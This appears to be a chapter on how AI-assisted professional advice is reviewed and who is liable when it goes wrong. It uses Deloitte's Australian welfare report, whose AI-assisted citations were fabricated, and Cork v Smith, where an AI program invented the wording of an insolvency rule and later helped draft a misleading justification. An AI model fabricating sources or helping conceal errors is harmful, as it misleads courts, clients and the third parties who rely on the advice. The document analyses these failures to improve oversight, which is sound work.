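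A surveying firm could do the same for expensive or unusual properties. The reviewer of the flat's valuation would ask why the surveyor disregarded the sale downstairs at £245,000, and the firm would not send the lender the report until the surveyor gave a good answer.

The procedure has limits. ACAR's *ISQM 2*, the Cambodian audit regulator's copy of the standard, states that the reviewer does not assess whether the whole audit complies with professional rules, and that the partner remains fully responsible for the audit's quality. The reviewer also usually works for the same firm as the partner. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA (2019), reported that its inspectors often found reviewers insufficiently objective, because partners' interests can be too closely aligned. In the UK, the *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) from the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council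 (FRC), lists the late involvement of senior reviewers among the common causes of poor audits.

### Reviewing the tool

American bank regulators set out their current method for reviewing tools in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three regulators issued together on 17 April 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, according to its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which would include a conventional valuation tool.

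The guidance relies on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to make others act on what they find.

Suppose a bank licenses the tool that valued the flat. Before anyone uses it, the bank's experts examine its design, assumptions and data, and ask whether it suits mortgage lending. They also compare its valuations with actual sale prices. Once the tool is in use, they keep checking its accuracy as the market changes, and the bank may have to adjust or replace it. Even if the supplier refuses to reveal the code, the bank should learn how the tool works and test its results. If the bank urgently needs the tool before testing is finished, it should warn users about the tool's limits and consider restricting its use.

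The bank should also consider its models together, because those that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time. A reviewer who tests each valuation tool separately could miss that they all use the same faulty sales database.

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from this guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover a chatbot that drafts valuation reports.

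Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old guidance covered separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge a model's developers in much more detail than the new guidance does. The new guidance mentions conflicting incentives, but gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation. This is reasonable in principle, since a separate department can do poor work. But an outsider or inspector can easily find out whom a reviewer reports to and how the bank pays them, while rigour is much harder to verify.

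### Reviewing the firm

The FRC's inspections of audit firms are an example of outside review. The FRC selects audits mainly by their risk and importance to the market. In 2025–26 it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms. Inspectors read the work on the most important parts of each audit, grade it and report their findings to the firm, which has to work out what went wrong and fix it. The FRC also inspects each large firm's quality system, including how the firm identifies risks, monitors its own work and corrects weaknesses.

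That year the FRC inspected 116 audits. It judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements and that three audits needed significant ones, down from ten the year before. At Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, at least 89% of audits needed no more than limited improvements, compared with 50% at BDO.

Inspecting individual audits as well as a firm's quality systems is useful because an inspector who reads only the firm's policies can miss problems in its audits. The FRC found that most of the largest firms were strengthening their quality systems, but that this did not always lead to consistently good audits.

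Surveyors, lawyers and doctors who use AI rarely face such a thorough review. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains that the requirement applies to large developers of frontier AI models. Those audits will not examine how a surveying firm uses the models.

### How audit firms monitor their own AI tools

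Audit firms are more used to reviews than most advisers, but the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found a large gap in how they monitor automated tools, some of which use AI. The regulator studied the six largest UK firms, using information they supplied in 2024. All six tested tools before release, although some had no written policy for this and had never put certain older tools through the formal process. Only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification documents.

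After release, the firms mainly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. A tool that overlooks the same kind of fraud in every audit could still have high usage figures.

In a news story reposted by CAalley, a KPMG representative replied that measuring the effect of such tools was a "subjective matter" and that the firm tracked their adoption carefully. Although audit quality is hard to reduce to a number, a firm can run a tool on old accounts that contain known errors, count how many it finds, and repeat the test after each update.

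The FRC's finding does not mean that the tools made audits worse, and firms may have improved their monitoring since 2024. But they have also expanded their use of generative AI, which was limited to assistants such as chatbots at the time of the review. By July 2026, some firms were using it to perform audit procedures and write up the results. *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the regulator published further advice in December on designing monitoring, including when to check, what to check and how to evaluate the results. That advice covers quality monitoring generally, so firms still have to work out how to apply it to AI.

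### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI-supported valuations are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, leaving 20 errors. If a second reviewer independently catches 60% of those, 8 remain (50 × 0.4 × 0.4).

The second reviewer may relax because someone has already checked the file. If they catch only 10% of the remaining errors, 18 are left, so the second review removes 2 errors instead of 12. The first reviewer may also relax, knowing that a colleague will check the file later. If the first catches only 40% and the second 10%, 27 errors remain (50 × 0.6 × 0.9), more than the 20 that one careful reviewer would have left.

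Two diligent reviewers can also miss the same errors. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are wrong floor areas, which both reviewers spot, and 20 come from a fault in the sales data that neither can see. Each reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, but the second adds nothing and 20 remain. To catch more, the firm would need a second reviewer with different evidence, such as someone who visits the flat or looks up sales in another database.

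### How many recommendations to sample

Firms that produce thousands of recommendations cannot review each one twice. If a share *p* of the recommendations is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When 2% are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including an error. A firm that wants a 95% chance needs to sample 149.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If they recognise only 60%, the share of valuations in which they would find an error falls from 2% to 1.2%, and the firm needs a sample of 249.

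Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 50 valuations, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%, since at that rate 5% of samples of that size would contain no errors. For a firm that values 10,000 flats a year, that would be 580 bad valuations. The RICS standard lets the firm choose the sample size.

Sampling works much better if the firm knows where errors are likely. Suppose 200 of the firm's 10,000 valuations are wrong, all of them among 1,000 flats with few recent sales nearby. One in five valuations in that group is wrong, so a random sample of 14 from it has more than a 95% chance of including an error. The firm should still sample some ordinary flats, because its guess about where the tool fails may be wrong. The FRC's inspectors also added lower-risk audits to their sample, and found no significant difference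 in quality between those audits and the rest.

### What makes a reviewer less independent

Seeing the AI system's answer first can compromise a reviewer's independence, even if they have never met the adviser. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion they saw was wrong. A reviewer of the flat should therefore look at the address, photographs and recent sales, and write down a price range before opening the report. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) suggests a similar approach for auditors, who might list a company's main risks themselves before comparing their list with the AI system's. Reviewing this way takes longer than reading a finished answer, so a firm may want to use it only for a random sample and for advice that could do serious harm.

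A reviewer who checks a valuation with the same tool that produced it will probably repeat the tool's mistakes, so whoever orders a second valuation should ask which tool the second surveyor will use.

Paying reviewers by output discourages careful work. At £20 a file, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each earns £120 an hour, and one who spends half an hour earns £40. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, although a manager can create a similar one by setting tight deadlines.

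The hope of future work can also influence a reviewer. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) describes guidance from November for auditors who share findings from their AI tools with the companies they audit. If the findings are not part of the audit, the auditor may appear to be showing off its technology to win more business, or may become too close to management. The auditor might also review its own suggestions at the next audit. The guidance does not ban sharing such findings, and auditors must still report matters such as serious weaknesses in a company's controls.

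Finally, a reviewer needs the power to stop the advice. If a surveying firm can send the report to the lender while the reviewer's questions are unanswered, the review may only document a mistake that has already cost the buyer money. The reviewer must also know that there is something to review, which the supervising solicitors in *Cork v Smith* did not.

### Can one AI system review another?

An AI reviewer costs little to run, does not get tired and can read every file, so firms would not need to rely on sampling. The FRC suggests having one language model review another's work, because different models may have different abilities and biases. It adds that even the same model can provide a useful review if the firm gives it different instructions.

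Recent evidence suggests that when one AI model reviews another's advice, the review is less independent than it looks. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or an architecture. Using another company's model for the review therefore helps, but the benefit may shrink as models improve, since accurate models also tend to share errors.

People's mistakes overlap much less than AI models' do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the earlier formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The models were older, including GPT-4o, and were making forecasts rather than reviewing advice.

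*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested AI reviewers more directly by comparing how language models and "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, marked work against written criteria. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even when told not to read the criteria too literally. More expensive versions had the same problem, and a decision model from another company showed a similar pattern. The paper counted disagreement with human markers as error, so some of the overlap may come from unwritten marking conventions or disagreement among the markers.

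A second AI system can still be useful. Suppose it reviews 1,000 valuations, of which 50 are wrong, and flags 20 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. A surveyor who examines the 50 flagged valuations will find errors in 40% of them, so the flags save a lot of time. But of the 950 valuations without a flag, 30 are still wrong. That is about 3%, not much better than the original 5%, so the firm should not treat the absence of a flag as approval.

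The usefulness of an AI review also depends on the type of mistake. A model that overlooked a ground-rent clause in a long lease may well find it on a second reading with narrower instructions. But if the sales data are wrong, rereading them will not help, whichever model does it. A simple program that looks up each sale at the Land Registry could then be a better check than the most advanced language model, because it uses a separate source.

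### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, whose IT system automates penalties for jobseekers. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, the review was meant to help the department assess problems with the system. Jobseekers were third parties to Deloitte's advice, but they could lose benefit payments through a fault in the system, and the department would use the advice to decide what to fix.

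Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, the firm identified defects in the system and found it hard to trace the rules back to legislation. The department, which had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report, published it.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited work by his colleagues that did not exist. He found more than a dozen fabrications, which the journalist Paul Karp reported in the Australian Financial Review, according to Accounting Times. DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* contain Karp's questions of 22 August. The report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written and an apparently non-existent article by Carolyn Adams. It also gave the wrong title for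 a real article by Terry Carney and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (AP, 2025).

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the government released in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. The department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. Before issuing the report, Deloitte's team also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of *Amato*, a court case about an automated welfare debt. The team had been trained to check AI output against its sources. A reviewer corrected some errors in the output but missed others.

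Six days later the department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, although Deloitte's letter claimed otherwise. It also noted that Deloitte had admitted that the team broke the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

Deloitte then carried out what it called an independent review, directed by its chief risk officer. On 26 September it sent a corrected report with new citations, a revised summary of *Amato* and a disclosure of the tool used on the code. The department published that version on 3 October. Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of the fee. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

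Both Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed and flawed method. That conclusion goes too far, because a false citation does not prove that a finding about computer code is wrong. Correcting the citations does not show that the finding is right, so a reviewer would have to retest part of the code analysis, perhaps by checking whether the law allowed each penalty in a sample. Deloitte mentions no such test in its letter about its review.

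The review was also less independent than its name suggests, because Deloitte had a reputation to protect and wanted its conclusions to stand, even if the chief risk officer had no part in the original work. The department could have asked another firm or a panel of academics to check those conclusions. It had hired Deloitte to provide independent scrutiny of an automated system, so the jobseekers were relying on work that itself needed to be checked.

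The refund went to the department, not the jobseekers. The errors could still have harmed the jobseekers by discrediting a report that had criticised the system on largely practical grounds. The department's secretary said in a statement reported by Region that a separate legal review was under way, so the jobseekers did not depend on Deloitte alone.

Rudge recognised the mistakes without access to Deloitte's prompts or working papers, because he knew the subject and the department had published the report. Anyone at Deloitte could have found the same errors by looking up the books in a library catalogue. Most advice that affects outsiders, such as a mortgage valuation or an insurer's medical report, never reaches a reader like him.

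### Should outsiders be able to demand a review?

People affected by advice often know things the adviser does not. A patient may see that an insurer's report describes the wrong operation, and someone buying a flat may know what the neighbours paid. Reviews requested by these people could therefore find more errors than reviews of randomly chosen files.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly refused patients ask for a review, and 10% of the others do, the reviewers receive 115 cases, including 20 wrong refusals. A random sample of 115 refusals would contain about six. But 30 wrongly refused patients never ask for a review, so the insurer would still need to sample unchallenged refusals.

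American health insurance already has a system of this kind. Patients in most private plans can ask for an outside review when coverage is refused on medical grounds, usually after an unsuccessful appeal to the insurer. Under one version, the plan must spread cases among at least three outside organisations and may not reward them for upholding refusals. The reviewer considers the case afresh, and the insurer must accept the decision. However, the reviewer normally sees the earlier refusal, so the review is not blind.

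The strongest argument against a general right to review is that people would use it to cause delay or gain an advantage. Many sellers would challenge a valuation just because it was low, and a buyer could lose the flat while a reviewer worked through the complaints. A firm could reduce this problem by asking for a specific reason, such as a wrong floor area or a missing sale. Confidentiality is easier to deal with, because the reviewer can read the client's file without showing it to the complainant.

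The people a recommendation is about have the strongest case for a right to review, since they are easy to identify and may have no claim in negligence. Known readers, such as the flat's buyer, also have a good case, as long as they can ask for a review before they are committed to the purchase. A right to ask helps very little when people do not know the advice exists, such as a pedestrian under a balcony, so inspections have to protect them. Where a government department commissions advice about thousands of people, publishing it lets specialists like Rudge check it on their behalf.

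A firm should also record why each successful request succeeded. If most of them concern flats with short leases, the firm should correct those valuations and stop using the tool on such flats until someone has retested it.

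## Who answers when nobody checked the recommendation?

### A rule that did not exist

In March 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court in London for a routine order. An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and a replacement needed to take over the companies he was running as administrator or liquidator. The draft order also gave him his "release", which frees an office-holder from liability for how he handled a case. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, the judge, Mullen (2026), says he knew of a power to discharge administrators but could find no express power to release liquidators, so on 20 March he asked the firm where to find one.

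A recently qualified solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The first answer relied on a rule about inspecting court files. Lawyer A suggested rule 12.37 of the Insolvency Rules instead, and the program replied that rule 12.37(5) expressly allowed release. When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, the program produced a convincing passage with two sub-paragraphs, along with a warning that the wording might not be accurate and that Lawyer A should check the government's legislation website. The real rule 12.37(5) deals only with who may apply when an outgoing office-holder is an administrator.

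Lawyer A emailed the invented text to the senior associate on the case without mentioning AI. The associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed and did not look up the rule.

On 30 March Lawyer A used the program to draft a letter to the court, and sent it to the senior associate and the partner shortly after noon. The partner assumed the quotation was accurate and approved the letter at 1.10pm. The senior associate gave it a cursory look, because the partner had already reviewed it, and approved it an hour later. Lawyer A then asked the program again what the rule said. Each of the next four answers included a recommendation to check the official text, which would take only a few minutes, according to the last. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, left the passage in italics after the words "which provides as follows",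 and filed the letter at 2.51pm.

The judge looked up the rule, found nothing like the quotation, and asked for an explanation. This time Lawyer A pasted the genuine rule into the program, which confirmed that the quoted words were not there and recommended admitting the error and withdrawing the claim. Lawyer A instead asked it to justify the original reference, and told the senior associate that the passage had been a summary. She replied that the letter should explain that the passage was a conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which supplied provisions to serve as X, Y and Z. The draft came with a note telling the firm to make sure that the explanation matched what had happened. The senior associate approved the draft, and nobody showed it to the partner.

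The second letter astonished the judge. He ordered the lawyers to explain themselves in witness statements, and the firm handed over 59 pages of Lawyer A's conversations with the program.

### What the judge decided

Judge Mullen made no final findings of fact, because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses and Lawyer A had not given evidence. On the material he had, both letters misled the court. He accepted that the partner and the senior associate had not meant to mislead it and did not know that Lawyer A had used AI. But either of them could have stopped the first letter by looking up the rule, and the senior associate should have found out what had gone wrong before approving the second.

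He found Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling". He thought the conversations suggested a serious lack of care rather than dishonesty, but he left it to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which disciplines solicitors in England and Wales, to investigate whether Lawyer A had honestly believed what the letters said.

The published judgment was itself a public admonishment of the firm, the partner and the senior associate. The judge did not name Lawyer A, since he would first have had to hear Lawyer A's side. He also thought contempt proceedings would be disproportionate. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA, and it agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs, including the cost of hiring new solicitors.

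The judge suggested that if the firm had given the true reason for the first error and apologised, the matter might have ended with paying those costs. Menzies (2026), writing for the accountancy body ICAS in *AI in practice*, also considers the response to the judge's query perhaps the most significant failure.

### Why the absent creditors were at risk

The creditors of the companies in liquidation had more to lose from the invented rule than anyone in court. Under the Insolvency Act, when a court removes the liquidator of a company in voluntary liquidation, the liquidator has to apply to a government minister for release. Once the release takes effect, the liquidator is no longer liable for anything done in the winding-up, except that a court can still order them to repay the company if they misused its property or neglected their duties. After release, a creditor needs the court's permission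 to apply for such an order.

Suppose a liquidator carelessly sells a company's warehouse for £400,000 when it is worth £600,000, leaving the creditors £200,000 less to share. A creditor who discovers this before the liquidator's release can go straight to court, but one who discovers it afterwards faces an extra obstacle. A release therefore matters most when there is a problem the creditors have not yet noticed, although nobody suggested that the practitioner in *Cork* had done anything wrong.

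An opponent in ordinary litigation would probably have looked up the rule. This application was uncontested, and judges decide such applications on paper, without legal argument, among their other daily paperwork. Judge Mullen said the court was particularly exposed because no opposing party could point out an error. He caught this error because he knew that part of the rules well enough to be surprised by it.

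English courts expect someone who applies for an order without telling the other side to disclose the points against granting it. The same thinking suggests that advisers should check AI output most carefully when nobody it affects will see it, as is often the case with mortgage valuations and insurers' medical reports.

### The individual and the supervisor

If the adviser owed the outsider a duty of care, the outsider can sue the individual who was careless, even if that person is an employee. Few do, because the employer has more money. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), however, a home buyer sued an employed surveyor over a careless mortgage valuation after the owner of his firm had gone bankrupt and the firm's insurance had ended. The Court of Appeal held the surveyor personally liable, although the buyer had never met or paid him. An employee who signs AI valuations for a failing firm runs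 the same risk.

Asking a senior colleague to check their work can protect a junior from a finding of negligence. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which led staff to give the baby too much oxygen. He had asked a more senior doctor to check his work, but that doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior had done what the law required and the senior had been negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.

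Like the junior doctor in *Wilsher*, Lawyer A asked for approval. The senior doctor in *Wilsher* could see everything he needed on an X-ray, but Lawyer A's supervisors did not know where the quotation came from or that the program had recommended checking it. A junior who wants the protection of a second opinion has to pass on the warnings along with the answer.

Vicarious liability for a junior's mistakes falls on the employer, so an outsider who sues the supervisor has to show that the supervisor was careless too. Professional rules are stricter. The SRA's code makes solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf. *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong*, a 2026 comment piece in Legal Futures, argues that firms' response to supervision failures rests on a misunderstanding of language models' output. One likely difficulty is that experienced lawyers judge a junior's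 work partly by how well it reads, which is a poor guide to the quality of AI output.

### The firm

A firm is vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness at work even if it was not careless itself. This can help an outsider. In one of the two appeals decided in *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the council had to pay Mr and Mrs Harris because the surveyor who carelessly valued their house was on its staff.

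Banning AI does not necessarily protect an employer from liability. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and caused an accident, although his employer had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, even though he did it badly. The same reasoning probably applies to a surveyor who secretly uses a forbidden chatbot to value a flat.

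A firm may avoid vicarious liability if the person at fault is an independent contractor. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), job applicants said that a doctor had assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank required. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor ran his own practice and the bank was one of his clients. An insurer that sends AI recommendations to self-employed doctors for approval might rely on the same defence.

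Vicarious liability also fails if no human was careless. A firm may then be liable for its own conduct, such as buying an untested tool or giving staff no time to use it properly. It cannot blame the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling.

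### Institutions that cannot delegate their duty

Some institutions owe a non-delegable duty, which means they can hand the work to someone else but remain liable if that person does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that the council had contracted out. The Supreme Court held that the council owed her such a duty because she was a child in its care, she had no say in how it arranged the lesson, and teaching her was part of the job it had taken on.

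The UKJT added a discussion of these duties to the final version of its statement. Its example is an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. As Mandagere explains, the trust cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect was the developer's fault, because diagnosis is integral to the care it has undertaken to provide. Mishcon de Reya report that such an institution is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The trust can then try to recover some of the money from whoever was at fault, including the developer, under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 (Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026)).

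The law is less clear when a tool fails even though everyone, including the developer, took reasonable care. *Woodland* described a duty that covers a contractor's negligence, and software cannot be negligent. The UKJT's view suggests that a trust would be liable, but the trust could argue that this would make it a guarantor of every machine it buys.

Because of this duty, the hospital's own patients do not need to find out which doctor trusted the tool too much. The duty is unlikely to help other third parties, because a lender has not taken the flat's buyer into its care, and neither has an insurer with a patient whose claim it is disputing.

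### The principal who did not read the advice

Principals who act on advice they have not read can still be held responsible. In 2007 the directors of Centro, an Australian shopping-centre group, approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and auditors had missed the error. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia held that the directors had breached their duties. They could take advice, but they also had to read the accounts and apply what they knew about the company's debts. The regulator brought that case. Shareholders who had lost money had to sue separately, and their case settled for A$200 million.

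A principal's obligations to the outsider vary. An insurer that refuses a claim because of a doctor's report it did not read is liable to the policyholder if the contract required it to pay, even when trusting the doctor was reasonable. A lender that passes on an independent surveyor's valuation is normally not liable to the buyer, as long as it chose a competent surveyor.

A principal's carelessness may also reduce its own damages. The UKJT gives the example of a driver who follows a route planned by AI despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. A lender that loses £50,000 recovers £40,000 if a court finds it 20% to blame for ignoring an obvious error in the valuation. The buyer's damages stay the same because the lender's fault is not attributed to the buyer.

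### What an outsider can start

Compensation, discipline and public explanation are separate consequences. In *Cork*, the firm paid its former clients' costs, the SRA received a report about the lawyers, and the judgment gave a public explanation. The creditors started none of this, although outsiders in England have several possible ways to seek such consequences.

| Route | Who can start it | What may follow |
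|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Someone to whom the adviser owed a duty | Compensation |
| Report to a professional regulator | Anyone | A warning, fine or ban, but usually no money for the outsider |
| Complaint about an insurer to the Financial Ombudsman Service | A policyholder or someone the policy was meant to benefit | Reasons, a changed decision or compensation |
| Judicial review of a public body | Anyone with a sufficient interest, usually within three months | A court may cancel the decision, but rarely awards damages |
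| Request for personal data | The person whom the data describe | A copy of the data and sometimes an explanation |

A patient whose insurer refuses a claim may do best to complain to the ombudsman, which is free and can decide whether the refusal was fair without first deciding whether the doctor owed the patient a duty. A law firm's clients can complain to the Legal Ombudsman, but most people on the other side of a transaction cannot.

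An outsider can report an adviser to a professional regulator but cannot make it investigate. In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority was looking into possible misuse of AI and had highlighted inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality, according to *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* (Dino, 2026). Two weeks later, Rose (2026) reported in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* that a registered foreign lawyer had been struck off, the most severe penalty available, for using misleading AI-generated quotations and citations to defend himself before the disciplinary tribunal.

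An explanation is often the hardest of these to get. The public knows how the invented rule reached the court only because a judge insisted on evidence and the firm released the program's records. The buyer of the flat would normally have to sue to see similar records. People affected by a public body's advice can ask for the body's records under freedom of information law, as happened with Deloitte's report in Australia.

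### Is the last person in the chain a scapegoat?

Several scholars argue that the human who approves an automated recommendation often takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

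One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them, although the panel was misleading.

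Lawton, Morgan and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). If an AI system recommends a treatment and the doctor only has to agree or disagree, the doctor does little more than a sense check but takes legal responsibility for the whole decision. Lawton and colleagues also worry about the distress of doctors who harm a patient by following a system they did not understand. They prefer systems that give doctors and patients useful information to discuss instead of a recommendation.

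Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that most relied on forms of human oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot perform well. He argued that such policies also make poor algorithms seem safe, which lets agencies adopt them and blame front-line staff for the results. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

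Even without computers, so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be difficult to say who is responsible for it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". He thought that individuals should answer for what they themselves contributed, and argued against placing all the blame on the person at the top or on the organisation as a whole.

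English law works better than one might expect when several people are at fault, at least for compensation. In *Cork*, either supervisor acting alone could have stopped the first letter, so each failure to check helped to cause the result. When several careless people cause the same loss, the outsider can usually recover all of it from any one of them, who then has to pursue the others.

Responsibility is difficult to assign when no single check would have mattered. Suppose a firm sends out a report once any two of its three reviewers approve it, and all three approve it unread. Each can argue that the report would have gone out anyway. Courts sometimes require only proof that each wrongdoer materially contributed to the damage, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why they could not do so in cases involving AI.

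### The case for holding the adviser responsible

The obvious answer is the adviser, who chose to use the tool, signed the report and took a fee for exercising judgement. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, took this view in October 2026, saying that solicitors are accountable for their use of AI (Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*). If advisers could blame an opaque tool, they would have less reason to check it, and the buyer of the flat might have no claim against anyone.

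*Cork* supports the reply. The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading panel, whereas Lawyer A had a series of warnings, free access to the official text and enough time to read it. The partner and the senior associate could also have read it. None of the three was a crumple zone in Elish's sense, because each could easily have prevented the error.

Other advisers have less control. A junior doctor does not choose the hospital's software, and an employed surveyor may lose their job for refusing to use the firm's valuation tool. The employer collects the fee and decides how many cases each person handles.

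### Two minutes per case

Suppose an insurer employs a doctor to approve refusals that an AI tool has recommended. She has two minutes for each, so she reviews 240 in an eight-hour day. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, that is 12 a day. Three of these have a mistake on the summary page, such as the wrong operation. The other nine are wrong because of something deep in the patient's file, which takes 12 minutes to read.

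The doctor can fairly answer for the first three, since two minutes is long enough to read a page. She could not have caught all the other nine. Reading every file properly would take 48 hours a day, which would require six doctors. Because the insurer chose to pay for only one, it should answer for the errors the other five would have found.

The doctor still has some choices. If the form says she has reviewed the patient's records, she should not sign it after reading only a summary. She can record what she did read, refuse to approve cases that need the full file, and tell the insurer that the quota is unsafe. A doctor who does this has a much better claim to be a crumple zone than one who signs 240 false statements a day without complaint.

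Courts partly recognise the difference. *Wilsher* held that inexperience is no excuse, because patients are entitled to the standard that goes with the post. But in *Mulholland v Medway NHS Foundation Trust* (2015), the judge said that a court must take account of the conditions in a busy emergency department when deciding what a competent doctor there would have done. An insurer that sets a quota to save money has a weaker excuse than a busy hospital, where the pressure comes from patients who need urgent help.

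Treating the doctor fairly can leave the third party worse off. If she did everything a competent doctor could do in two minutes, she was not negligent, and the insurer is not vicariously liable for her. The patient then needs a claim against the insurer itself. A policyholder can rely on the contract, but the buyer of a flat, who has no contract with the surveying firm, would have to argue that the firm was careless to organise the work this way and issue the report in its own name.

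The time a reviewer has is a good guide to which of the two arguments applies. Individuals should answer for errors they had a realistic chance to catch, and organisations for the rest. Green's proposal would help to establish in advance which errors those are. If the insurer tests the doctor with planted errors and she finds only a quarter of them in two minutes, it cannot honestly describe her as a safeguard against the other three-quarters.

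### Will there be insurance to pay the outsider?

Winning a claim is little use if the adviser cannot pay. Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors-and-omissions cover, pays when a professional's mistake makes them liable to someone else. If a surveying firm becomes insolvent, the buyer can claim directly from its insurer under English law. But the buyer gets no better rights than the firm had, so an exclusion that would defeat the firm's claim also defeats the buyer's.

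Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers therefore covered AI losses under ordinary policies, a practice known as "silent AI". Insurers are now changing their policy wording because one faulty system can lead to thousands of identical claims at once, and they have little history on which to base prices.

In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. General liability insurance mainly covers risks such as accidents on business premises, so this form would not usually decide whether a surveyor has cover for a bad valuation. Similar exclusions are also reaching professional policies. In 2025 the American insurer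 W. R. Berkley drafted one that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. By November 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors-and-omissions insurance, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

The wording is open to dispute. According to Lyons, the standard form defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text and images. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a valuation tool that returns only a number might not. The words "arising out of" are also broad. If a surveyor measures a flat wrongly and then uses a chatbot to tidy up the report, an insurer with a similar clause in its professional policy could dispute the claim even though the chatbot did not cause the error.

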